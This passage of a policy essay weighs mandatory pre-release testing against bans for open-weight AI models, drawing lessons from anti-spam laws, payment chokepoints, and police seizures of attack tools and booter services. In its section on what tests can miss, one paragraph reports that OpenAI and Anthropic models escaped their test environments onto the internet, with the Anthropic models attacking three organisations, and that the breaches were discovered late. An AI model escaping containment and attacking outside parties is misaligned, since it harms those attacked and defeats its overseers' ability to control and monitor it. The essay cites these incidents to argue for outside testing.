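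The number of makers matters because a single release can supply everyone, as Biddle and colleagues argued about leaked films. Suppose that each maker has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* makers does so is 0.95ⁿ, which is 77% for five makers but only 8% for fifty. If one of the five is outside the law and has a 50% chance instead, the 77% falls to 41%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the view depends on production staying costly, so that makers stay few, and on the law being able to reach nearly all of them. Somebody must also be able to recognise a dangerous model before its release.

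Even if all of this holds, the approach does nothing about models already public, or about dangerous fine-tunes people make from them.

### What Amodei proposes instead of a ban

In the statement, which Anthropic published on its website, Amodei says he is most worried that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights. The most dangerous ones might be trained in secret and go only to the Chinese army and security services.

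Amodei's secondary concern is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that do not reliably behave as their developers intend. Amodei accepts that open-weight models may be riskier than private ones in this respect, partly because nobody can withdraw released weights. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". That is a good reason to doubt that a ban would reduce these risks directly, but it could do so indirectly. Many Chinese developers also sell access to their open models, and losing American customers could leave them less money to train the next one.

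Amodei supports three other measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets a developer build a better model than its own chips would allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or private, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

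Chip controls and action against distillation mainly address the fear of a hostile government. Amodei thinks chip controls also reduce misuse indirectly, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. Testing deals with misuse directly.

The statement doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails. MacCarthy would ban it because, according to the article in Tech Policy Press, mandatory reviews would otherwise have no force. Acting before release therefore still involves a ban, but a narrower one that only forbids a developer to publish a particular model.

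### Testing Chinese models instead of banning them

In Just Security, MacCarthy writes that the proposed condition on access to the American market would apply to Chinese and American models alike, with tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. China already imposes a similar condition for a different purpose. A developer from any country must show the Cyberspace Administration of China that the model complies with the state's content rules before offering it to the Chinese public. American government scientists have made a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3, which MacCarthy takes as evidence that testing Chinese open models is feasible.

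A condition on market access works before release only if the developer waits for the result. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, so testers had a short time to try the model before anyone could copy it. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that the American review of new models before release is officially voluntary, so Moonshot had no duty to wait for the testers. If a developer publishes the weights first and the model then fails, American officials have to go back to restricting copies through hosts and cloud companies.

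### Khawam's chokepoints

Khawam, who formerly advised the US State Department on export controls, would apply such controls at chokepoints, the stages that a developer cannot easily avoid and the law can reach. Khawam's September article opens with a case from June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's private models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

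Distillation may offer a better chokepoint. Distilling a private model at scale takes many queries, and Chinese laboratories have relied on fraudulent accounts and the middlemen who supply them. In *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (Just Security, spring 2026), Khawam wants the government to identify the laboratories and middlemen publicly. It could then place them on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to a foreign organisation, and freeze their assets if they carried on. Khawam would keep the sanctions optional so that the government could bargain by offering to withhold them. American developers would also share details of the attacks more freely. They now limit this sharing for fear of breaking antitrust law.

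Khawam acknowledges that the public record does not show how much any Chinese laboratory depends on distillation, so nobody can say how far one would fall behind without it. The article also cites an analysis of how abilities extracted by a few laboratories spread to others through published techniques and open-weight releases. A list of named companies cannot easily stop that spread. Controls on distillation therefore have to work before the distilled model is public, just like controls on any other model.

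### Developers in other countries

American rules do not stop foreign developers from releasing models. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model, according to the legal site Lawfare. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, so the order did not cause the release, but it could not prevent the release either. Rio's model is weaker evidence that there are many developers, because the city built it on a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the order helped Chinese developers, since Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 18 days while cheaper open models remained available.

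Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to agree. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons made with AI may be possible because it is in China's interest too. MacCarthy suggests a neutral international agency whose assessments all governments would accept.

Beijing may also restrict releases for its own reasons. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. The Sinica Podcast discussed a *Financial Times* report that China's commerce ministry was leading talks with large cloud companies on the subject. Export restrictions would require Chinese developers to get a regulator's approval before publishing, although such restrictions are not safety tests.

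Amodei's measures may conflict with each other. The United States would be asking China to submit its best models to joint safety tests while denying it chips and punishing its laboratories for distillation. The chip controls give China a reason to refuse, although rival governments have cooperated on weapons before, and China may want protection from pandemics regardless of the chip trade.

### Cheaper production

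If training gets cheaper, the number of makers will grow even if governments cooperate. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve models through more efficient algorithms and designs, not only through more computing power. DeepSeek produced highly competitive open-weight models even though American controls limited the computing power available to Chinese companies. Michael Schiffer writes in Just Security that export controls "may buy time" but are unlikely to succeed when open releases and fine-tuning communities have spread innovation around the world.

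Supporters of the controls reply that chips still matter. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, says China has a large and growing deficit in computing power, which its developers try to make up by smuggling chips and using foreign hardware remotely, among other means. They would hardly go to this trouble if the controls had no effect on them. Lawfare adds that Huawei's chips perform worse than Nvidia's best and that Chinese firms cannot make as many.

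This reply shows that controls can keep Chinese developers behind American ones, which is what matters for military competition. Misuse is different, because a model that can help someone make a virus remains just as dangerous after better models exist. If training keeps getting cheaper, more developers will be able to build such a model, and control before release will only have delayed the danger.

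A delay is useful if defenders can prepare in the meantime. Amodei writes that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier, and that defending against an engineered virus would take years even in the best case. If both estimates are right, a few months might be long enough to repair some vulnerable software but not to prepare for a pandemic. For biological weapons, Amodei's case therefore depends on making the gap much longer or on getting China to test its models too.

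### What a test can miss

MacCarthy concedes that passing the tests would not guarantee safety, but expects them to reduce the risk to "a manageable level". The article gives no evidence for this. MacCarthy would also keep testing models after release and withdraw any found to be flawed. Withdrawal works for a private model but not for downloaded copies of an open one, so the tests have to find an open model's flaws before release.

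The test also has to cover fine-tuned versions of the model that nobody has made yet. Testers therefore need to remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them. Even then, someone may later find a better way to draw out a dangerous ability.

Developers and governments do not agree on what counts as passing a pre-release test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of policy on open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of release, with more openness for models that have been shown to be safer. Starting with a narrow tier would make some mistakes less harmful, because a developer who finds a problem while only a few trusted users have access can still stop the wider release.

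Recent incidents give some reason to doubt developers' own testing. After the OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that its models had also escaped onto the internet and attacked three organisations. MacCarthy notes that both companies discovered the breaches only days or weeks after they happened. Failing to contain and monitor a model is different from failing to measure its abilities, but these incidents are still an argument for outside testers.

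Testers can also make the opposite mistake and block a harmless model. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post, favours safety standards for AI but treats blocking a release as a much stronger step that governments should rarely take. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that restricting open releases would be a prior restraint, a ban on expression before publication, which American courts view with great suspicion. But Mark and Scher also think the US constitution probably does not protect weights as speech. Vagle would build free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech.

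### A ban by other means

Some critics think that Amodei's measures would suppress open models without an explicit ban. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, an article for the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while trying to outlaw the conditions that make good open models possible. Masnick argues that if tests catch dangerous abilities regardless of how a model acquired them, action against distillation adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper competitors. Mandatory testing could also become a box-ticking exercise that only the largest companies can afford. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has raised a similar concern about safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

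Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells access to private models and has released no open-weight ones. MacCarthy, who supports testing, regards the company's position on distillation as an indirect way to eliminate its main open-weight competitors.

Masnick's point about distillation is correct if every developer has to pass the tests. If Chinese developers do not have to, limiting distillation could reduce the number of capable models that appear without any test. Amodei's main reason for limiting distillation is military competition, which safety tests would not affect, and Masnick says little about this reason. Amodei welcomes industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. This would spare most small developers the cost of testing, but not a medium-sized company trying to build an open model that competes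 with the best private ones.

Whether mandatory testing would amount to a ban depends on the standard. If testers judge a model with its safeguards in place, many open models could pass, but testers would learn little about what a fine-tuned version could do. If they judge it with the safeguards removed, an open model could pass only if it lacked the dangerous ability, while a private model with that ability might pass because its owner can monitor users and block requests. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which may make open-weight models safer. Until developers have a reliable method like this, a strict standard could keep the most capable models private even if no law explicitly banned open weights.

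## Do anti-spam laws change what offenders do?

Anti-spam laws punish conduct, as Schnapper-Casteras recommends for AI models. Researchers and security companies have counted spam since before the first of the American and Canadian laws took effect, so the record shows fairly well which senders respond to a legal threat.

### What the American and Canadian laws require

CAN-SPAM took effect on 1 January 2004. According to the FTC's guide for businesses, *CAN-SPAM Act*, advertisers must use a truthful sender name and subject line, identify the message as an advertisement, include a postal address, offer a way to opt out and honour opt-outs within ten business days. Some ways of sending spam, such as relaying it through other people's computers without permission, are crimes punishable by prison.

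The CAN-SPAM Act does not require the recipient's consent, so a company may email millions of strangers as long as it follows the act's rules and stops emailing anyone who asks it to. Recipients cannot sue. In *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, the criminologist Alex Kigerl (2015) writes that only the FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers can enforce the act. They seldom do, because the FTC is short of money and providers gain little from pursuing spammers.

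Canada's law, in force since 1 July 2014, takes the opposite approach and prohibits commercial messages to anyone who has not properly consented, according to Mondaq's *New Canada Anti-Spam Legislation Effective July 1, 2014*. Pillsbury's *New Canadian Anti-Spam Rules to Take Effect July 1, 2014* reports that the law applies to messages sent or opened on computers in Canada, with fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $10 million for organisations.

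### Compliance after 2004

MX Logic, an email security company, drew a random sample of 10,000 spam messages every week during 2004 and checked whether they complied with CAN-SPAM. InternetNews' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005) reports that 97% did not comply. Compliance was lowest in July, at 0.54%, and rose to 7% by December.

The rise may not mean that the law was gradually improving compliance, because another count found a decline. Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, cites a study of about 1,100 messages in which 14.3% complied six months after the act and 5.7% two years after it. For the middle of 2004, this study's figure is more than 25 times MX Logic's, probably because the two used different mailboxes and different tests of compliance. The two counts differ too much to establish a trend, but in both, the great majority of spam broke the law.

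Samples of spam also leave out many senders who obey the law, such as shops that email only willing customers, so these counts can't show how many businesses changed their practices to comply. The counts also lack a baseline from before 2004.

Kigerl's own study had such a baseline. It used 2,071,965 messages that arrived between February 1998 and December 2008 at bait addresses, which exist only to attract spam. Software counted each month's messages and checked them for an opt-out, a postal address and a subject line that matched the text. Kigerl then tested whether any of these measures changed in January 2004 by more than its earlier pattern would predict.

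The volume of spam did not change significantly, nor did the shares that had an opt-out, had a postal address or came from American internet addresses. The share with accurate subject lines fell by about nine percentage points. However, that decline had begun in 2002, and the software often disagreed with a human reader about which subject lines were accurate.

The result on volume is weaker than it sounds. Spam varied so much from month to month that, given the study's standard error, the data were compatible with anything from a fall of about half to a rise of about two-thirds. The test also looked for a sudden shift, but a law might work gradually as courts convict people. Other counts from the period conflict. The FTC found that the number of spam messages it received each day had levelled off, while the security firm MessageLabs reported that spam grew from 60% to 80% of all email in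 the act's first year.

### Trials, fines and time in custody

An unenforced law can hardly deter anyone, so Kigerl next compared spam with enforcement month by month. The doctoral dissertation *Evaluation of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2014) analysed 5,490,905 messages from March 1998 to November 2013. It tested 17 measures of spammers' behaviour against 11 measures of enforcement, public opinion and attention, controlling for economic and technological trends.

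A graph of the monthly totals again shows no obvious change in January 2004, or in May 2008, when new rules under the act clarified its requirements. But months with more ongoing trials and more convictions preceded months with less spam. Fines had no measurable effect, perhaps because many spammers earn enough to pay them.

More news articles about detained spammers preceded more spam, but more total days in detention preceded less. Kigerl suggests that short detentions make the punishment look trivial and embolden other spammers, while long ones deter them. Kigerl therefore recommends longer prison sentences and more prosecutions.

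These findings are correlations and could have other explanations. A surge in spam might lead the police to arrest more spammers and journalists to write more about it, in which case the news coverage would not have caused the spam. Long detentions might reduce spam because the prisoners can't send any, even if nobody else is deterred. Some of the results may also be due to chance. Testing 17 measures against 11 gives 187 comparisons, and about nine of them would pass the usual 5% test of significance even if enforcement had no effect. The results suggest that trials matter more than the text of the statute, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much more.

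Prosecutions might also push spammers abroad. *Email spam origins* (2016), which uses a sample of the same size from the same years, found that more trials and more media attention predicted less spam with American internet addresses or domain names. The link was strongest for domain names. Spammers can buy a domain name for less than a dollar, so some of this change may only mean that they registered their names elsewhere.

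### Who cut back in Canada

The main evidence on Canada's stricter law comes from Cloudmark, another email security company. According to ITBusiness.ca, Cloudmark found that after July 2014, spam sent from Canada fell by 37% and all email received in Canada fell by 29%. The average share of received email that was spam hardly changed, from 16.5% to 16.6%.

*Study Reports Big Drop in Spam Following Canadian Anti-Spam Law Implementation*, by the law professor Michael Geist, quotes Cloudmark's explanation for the drop, which is that Canadians had been getting a lot of marketing email that was not technically spam but lacked the consent the law now required. Marketers could no longer add people to a list just because those people had overlooked a tick-box. Sellers of bootleg medicines and diet pills carried on as before. Ken Simpson, who runs the anti-spam company MailChannels, similarly says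 in Infosecurity Magazine's *Spam Plummets 37% in Canada* that businesses in a "grey area" were taking steps to comply but offshore spammers did not seem deterred.

Canada's law was less useful to Canadians because so much spam crossed the border. The United States was the source of 53% of the spam Canadians received and the destination of 78% of the spam sent from Canada. Much of the law's benefit therefore went to Americans, while Canadians kept receiving email from a country that allows companies to email strangers.

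Cloudmark's figures, however, don't entirely fit its explanation. If all email fell by 29% and spam's share stayed the same, the amount of spam reaching Canadians must also have fallen by about 29%, but ITBusiness.ca reports no significant change. If the amount had stayed the same, spam's share would have risen to about 23%. Perhaps Cloudmark calculated the average share on a different basis from the totals. If spam did fall as much as other email, something besides marketers' obedience probably contributed, because professional spammers abroad had little reason to cut back.

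The published comparison also doesn't include a country that had no new law. National Law Review's *New Anti-Spam Rules to Protect Canadian Residents Take Effect* notes that businesses had a grace period of 6 to 36 months for people they already dealt with, so Cloudmark took its measurements before the law fully applied. The 37% fall in outgoing spam is better evidence that senders within the law's reach changed what they did, although it would also include any Canadian senders who moved to American servers.

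The first major fines came in March 2015, so any business that cut back before then was responding only to the threat of fines. Compu-Finder, the subject of 26% of all complaints, was fined $1.1 million, and the Vancouver dating site PlentyOfFish agreed to pay $48,000. The largest penalty under the American act, $2.95 million, was also against an established company, the security-camera maker Verkada, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Gets Record Penalty in CAN-SPAM Enforcement Action*.

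This pattern partly supports the argument that only the law-abiding obey a ban. But law-abiding senders were causing some of the nuisance. If recipients did not want the marketing email that disappeared, the law helped them even though it did not stop professional spammers.

### Why spammers depend on a few banks

Spammers beyond the reach of Canadian or American law still need a way to take their customers' money. Most work on commission for online shops, which run the websites, collect the payments and post the goods. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this business from email to delivery. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam, followed them to shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders.

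One advertisement for Viagra shows how international the trade was. A botnet, a network of infected computers under a criminal's control, sent the email. The link used a domain name from a Russian registrar and led to a web page hosted in Brazil. The payment page was on a server in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and ten days later the pills arrived from India.

A spammer can replace most of this chain quickly and cheaply, because thousands of companies offer hosting, and domain names cost very little. Banks are much harder to replace, because few will knowingly serve such shops and opening a new account takes days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues obtained bank records for 76 of their orders and found that only 13 banks had handled the payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised each shop. The researchers concluded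 that cutting off payments would damage the trade more than taking down websites would.

### What happened when shops lost their accounts

Brand owners and card networks soon put this idea into practice. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on sales of medicines and counterfeit goods, and that November brand owners began submitting complaints. A brand owner would order a counterfeit of its own product, and the card network would identify the shop's bank and threaten it with fines. The fines were based on the banks' contracts with the card networks, not on anti-spam law, though the White House had helped negotiate the procedure.

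McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results in *Priceless*. Over two years, they placed 429 successful orders with 40 sales operations, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software, and obtained details of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

The table shows what happened the next time the researchers ordered from an operation that had stopped using an account. The columns for accounts without complaints cover those that went out of use for other reasons.

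| Result of the next order | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Payment through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

A complaint usually forced the seller to change banks but did not usually end the business. Across the two trades, 21% of accounts had no further successful order after a complaint, compared with 18% without one. Only the software sellers stopped more often after complaints, and that result is based on six accounts out of 16.

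Other evidence suggests that the software sellers were hit harder than these small numbers indicate. One large software company pursued every seller and every new account the sellers opened. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the operations selling pirated software had closed. McCoy and colleagues found two exceptions, which had kept their banks by dropping the large company's products but still sold pirated copies of other companies' software.

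The campaign against medicines was less thorough, and the sellers found more ways around it. In 2010, about 10% of their card payments carried a false business category. By the last two months of the study, close to 70% did, with medicines labeled as groceries or cosmetics. Some sellers replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions to avoid trademark complaints. Others demanded photo identification to keep out undercover buyers, which also drove away real ones. One spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Changing banks was expensive because the old bank could keep money it had held back as security, in many cases more than $1 million.

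Cutting off payments can therefore almost shut down a trade if someone pursues every seller and every replacement account. But McCoy and colleagues measured bank accounts and sales, not email, so their study doesn't show that anyone received less spam. A spammer whose shop closed could advertise a different one or turn to fraud that needs no card payments.

### The disconnection of McColo

Spam fell much more clearly when McColo, a hosting company in California, went offline. McColo hosted the computers that controlled several large botnets. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, writes that complaints had achieved little until the *Washington Post* investigated. The two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off on 11 November 2008 after seeing the newspaper's findings.

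According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), the botnets hosted at McColo had been sending more than 75% of the world's spam. Spamhaus, which compiles lists of known spam sources, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60% after the disconnection. When McColo got back online for a few hours through another provider, the infected computers started sending spam again, which is strong evidence that the disconnection caused the fall. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found reductions in 87% of the regions that spam came from.

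But spam began to rise again within two weeks. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) reports that after about a month, one security firm put spam at less than half its old level and another put it at around two-thirds. By the second half of March 2009, four months after the disconnection, Google's figures showed that spam had returned to its old level (Hines, 2009, *Google*).

If spam fell by 60% and then climbed back steadily over four months, the disconnection prevented about five weeks' worth of spam. That is a large benefit from two companies' decisions, but it would be hard to repeat. InternetNews' *Report Says Spam Arms Race Escalating* describes how criminals designed the next generation of botnets to survive the loss of a host. After the booter seizures of 2022, attack volumes recovered even faster, in about six weeks.

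### Filters and the cleaner inbox

Reports of the drop in spam after McColo's disconnection ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low figures probably came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had blocked much of it, so people with good filters would have noticed a much smaller change than the headlines suggested.

Clayton's data, from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, support this. Ordinary email stayed fairly steady while spam dropped sharply, but much of the spam that vanished was easy to catch. Until the disconnection, simple checks rejected between 32% and 56% of spam before it reached the provider's main filter. One check, which rejected messages to nonexistent addresses, discarded as many as 900,000 emails in a day before the disconnection and about 50,000 a day afterwards.

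Filtering is the main alternative to law as an explanation for cleaner inboxes. If law were the main reason, spammers would be sending much less than they used to. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* puts spam at 44.99% of all email worldwide, down 2.28 percentage points from 2024. Kigerl cites an estimate of 45% for 2003, the year before CAN-SPAM took effect, and a Microsoft estimate of 97% for 2009.

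These estimates come from different organisations, so the match between 2003 and 2025 may be a coincidence. The data also do not show why spam's share of email appears to have fallen since 2009. But spam is still common. If almost half of all email is spam and most people see only a little of it, filters must be removing most of the rest.

Filters can lead spammers to send more spam. Kigerl mentions a spam operation that found one buyer for every 12.5 million messages. If a better filter halves the number of messages that get through, the spammer must send twice as many to make the same sales, at almost no extra cost. Spam volume can then rise while recipients see no more of it, so volume is a poor measure of harm. Filters also give spammers a reason to disobey CAN-SPAM, because a message with a truthful sender name and a clear label is easier to block.

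Filtering has not stopped email fraud. Kaspersky, which sells email security, describes scammers who send their messages through Google Forms or OpenAI's account invitations so that the email comes from a server that filters accept. The company blocked over 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments in 2025, 15% more than the year before (Kaspersky, 2026). APWG, an industry group, counted 3.8 million phishing attacks, which trick people into giving away passwords or card numbers, in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report*, slightly more than in 2024. Both figures count attempts rather than money lost.

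Spam filtering works as well as it does partly because email users want spam blocked, and it does not require the spammer's cooperation. People who download banned software want it, so they have no reason to install a filter that would block it.

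## Does enforcement against attack tools reduce attacks or move them?

Many countries have made it a crime to supply tools for attacking computers, and police have arrested people who run attack services and seized their websites. Researchers have compared the number of denial-of-service attacks before and after both kinds of measure.

### How the offences spare lawful tools

Laws against attack tools spare dual-use software mainly by requiring intent. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime also considers what the program is primarily for. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025) notes that Rwanda became the convention's 78th party in January 2025. A newer United Nations convention has its own article on the "misuse of devices", and 64 states signed the treaty on the first day, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dispatch from Hanoi*.

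The British offence depends almost entirely on the person's state of mind. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which the government publishes under *Computer misuse offences*, covers any "article", whatever its design. It is a crime to make or supply one intending that someone use it for hacking, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. Better Regulation's *Obtaining articles for purposes relating to computer misuse* reproduces a May 2015 amendment that made it a crime to obtain a tool for one's own hacking as well as for passing on.

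Under section 202c of Germany's criminal code, in force since August 2007, liability depends more on the program itself. The section forbids preparing to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such a crime.

### What security researchers feared

In Britain the problem was the word "likely" in the act. Someone who writes a free testing tool with thousands of users can be fairly sure that a few are criminals, and may wonder whether that is enough for a conviction. In 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service published a list of public-interest factors for prosecutors to weigh before charging anyone. Such guidance can make a prosecution less likely, but it does not make the conduct legal. The CyberUp Campaign, which wants the act reformed, replied in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) that only a change in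 the law could reassure researchers.

In Germany, some developers took their tools offline or moved them abroad when section 202c took effect. Two years later, the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed complaints against it as inadmissible, reasoning that the offence did not cover dual-use tools merely because criminals could use them. The developers had been more cautious than the law required. This is consistent with the claim that law-abiding people react most to a ban, although nobody counted how many criminals changed their behaviour.

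A larger dispute followed in December 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate their export controls, added controls on "intrusion software". The members wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance systems to repressive governments. The rules covered products that create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. Researchers feared they would need a licence to tell a foreign colleague, or even the foreign maker of a program, about a flaw they had found. In 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of the rules.

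The US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the controls in May 2015, received hundreds of mostly critical comments and withdrew it. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The controls also exempt software that is already public, so they can restrain a company that sells a surveillance system but not someone who downloads a free tool.

### Attacks on countries that joined the convention

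The most detailed evidence on whether such laws reduce attacks concerns the Budapest Convention as a whole. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) compared denial-of-service attacks on 106 countries, using records from 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Twenty-three of these countries enforced the convention during that period.

The researchers measured the number of attacked internet addresses relative to the number of computers connected to the internet in each country. They compared each country with itself before and after it began to enforce the convention. They removed any change that affected all countries on the same day, as well as each country's own steady trend. They also controlled for national cybercrime laws, which mattered because 20 of the 23 countries passed such laws in the same years.

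Enforcing the convention was associated with at least 11.8% fewer attacks. HKUST, the university where Hui works, reports a fall of up to 68.7% for countries that joined without reservations, which it says would mean 96 fewer victims per country per day. Twelve of the 23 countries had made reservations, and attacks did not decline in those countries as a group. One important reservation concerned the duty to preserve stored computer data at another country's request. Without that duty, evidence may disappear before foreign police can ask for it.

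The estimates, converted from the study's logarithmic scale to percentages, vary greatly by year. Attacks on enforcing countries were an estimated 28% higher than expected in 2004, about the same as expected in 2005, and between 22% and 34% lower in each year from 2006 to 2008. Only a few countries enforced the convention in 2004, so that year's increase may reflect something peculiar to them. The estimated reduction grew with time since joining, from 19% in the first year to 67% in the fourth. This is consistent with police needing time to learn to work together, but the fourth-year figure is based only on countries that joined by 2005.

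Hui and colleagues also collected posts from a hacker forum. Some users worried about extradition or compared countries to find the most lenient. One wrote that "Canada is a good choice, since the laws are very friendly". When another user asked whether denial-of-service attacks were illegal in Switzerland, someone answered, "No one ever gets caught so it doesn't matter." The posts make it plausible that some attackers consider the law, but don't indicate how many do.

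### What the comparison can and cannot identify

A comparison between countries exaggerates the benefit if attacks move from one country to another. Suppose two similar countries each suffer 100 attacks. One joins the convention, and six of its attacks move to the other. The country that joined now has 94 attacks, 11% fewer than the other's 106, but the total is still 200.

Hui and colleagues found evidence of such displacement. Countries outside the convention suffered more attacks if more of their network connections led to countries that enforced it. HKUST reports that victim numbers rose in non-enforcing countries, and that the researchers considered the deterrent effect of piecemeal enforcement "ambiguous at best". The study cannot show how much of the 11.8% was displacement, because its model removes changes common to all countries and so also removes any change in the world total.

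The study also can't isolate the effect of banning attack tools, because a country that joins the convention has to outlaw the attacks themselves, give its police new powers to collect evidence and help foreign investigators. A country could make a reservation about preserving data and still outlaw attack tools. If the tool ban had caused most of the decline in attacks, countries that made this reservation should have had some decline too. Attackers' fear of getting caught is the better explanation, though countries that make reservations may also differ from the others in ways the model missed.

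The data also record where the victims were, not the attackers. *Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), an earlier study by two of the three researchers, examined where attacks came from, using data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007. It estimated that joining the convention reduced attacks from a country by 16% to 25%. This makes it less likely that the later result only reflected attackers choosing foreign victims. But attackers often use infected computers without the owners' knowledge, so the location of the computer sending an attack is weak evidence of where the attacker lives.

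Countries do not join treaties at random, and a government that joins may improve its network security at the same time. The 2017 study also covers only attacks with randomly forged sender addresses, and it ends in 2008, before renting attacks became common. It did not count copies of attack tools, so attacks may have fallen while just as many people had the software.

### Seizures before 2020

Booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, give police a more definite target. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used decoy computers to record five years of the type of attack that booters mostly sell. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for seasonal variation and the long-term rise in attacks. They then looked for events that might explain the periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction,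 and found five such events.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences a creator of the Mirai botnet, and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
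| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Inferring causes from the dips is risky, because there were so many arrests, trials and takedowns in these years that one is likely to fall near any dip. Collier and colleagues accept that unknown factors may be responsible. However, the running totals that booters publish to attract customers show dips at the same times as the decoy data. The differences between countries also make sense. After the December 2018 seizures, attacks on American targets fell by 49%, while attacks on French targets hardly changed, perhaps because French speakers have their own booters.

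Closing the HackForums section had the longest-lasting effect and was probably the cheapest of these measures. It followed a phone call between an FBI agent and the forum's owner, and prevented about four weeks' worth of attacks. The takedown of Webstresser, then the largest booter, prevented less than a week's worth. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for a month afterwards, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation.

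Arrests alone did little to reduce attacks. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) covers five campaigns with a total of 45 arrests. Three of the campaigns, with 38 of the arrests, had no significant effect on attacks. Booter operators told the researchers that police were unlikely to pursue them across borders, and that they would avoid the mistakes that got others caught.

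### The seizures that began in December 2022

On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of the booters in operation. A second wave on 5 May 2023 took 13 addresses from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost an address in the first. Vu and colleagues measured the effect using four sets of attack records. The last column of the table gives their estimates of the first wave's effect, adjusted for trend and season and converted to percentages.

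| Source of the records | Attacks per week before | Attacks per week after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (academic decoy computers) | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% |
| AmpPot (academic decoy computers) | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% |
| Netscout (security company), main booter attack type | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% |
| Booters' own published counts | 55 million | 45 million | −13% |

Vu and colleagues put the fall at 20–40%. Attacks fell in all four sources, but the size of the fall is uncertain. For Hopscotch alone, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 3% to 62%. Two sources also had a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures, so the researchers treat their estimate as an upper limit on what the police achieved.

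Attacks fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks, so the total reduction was between one and two and a half weeks' worth of attacks. The FBI's smaller operation in 2018 seems to have prevented more. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the four sources.

Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, half of them within 42 hours. The median time between registering a new address and getting the site running fell from eight hours after the first wave to two hours after the second.

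### Where the customers went

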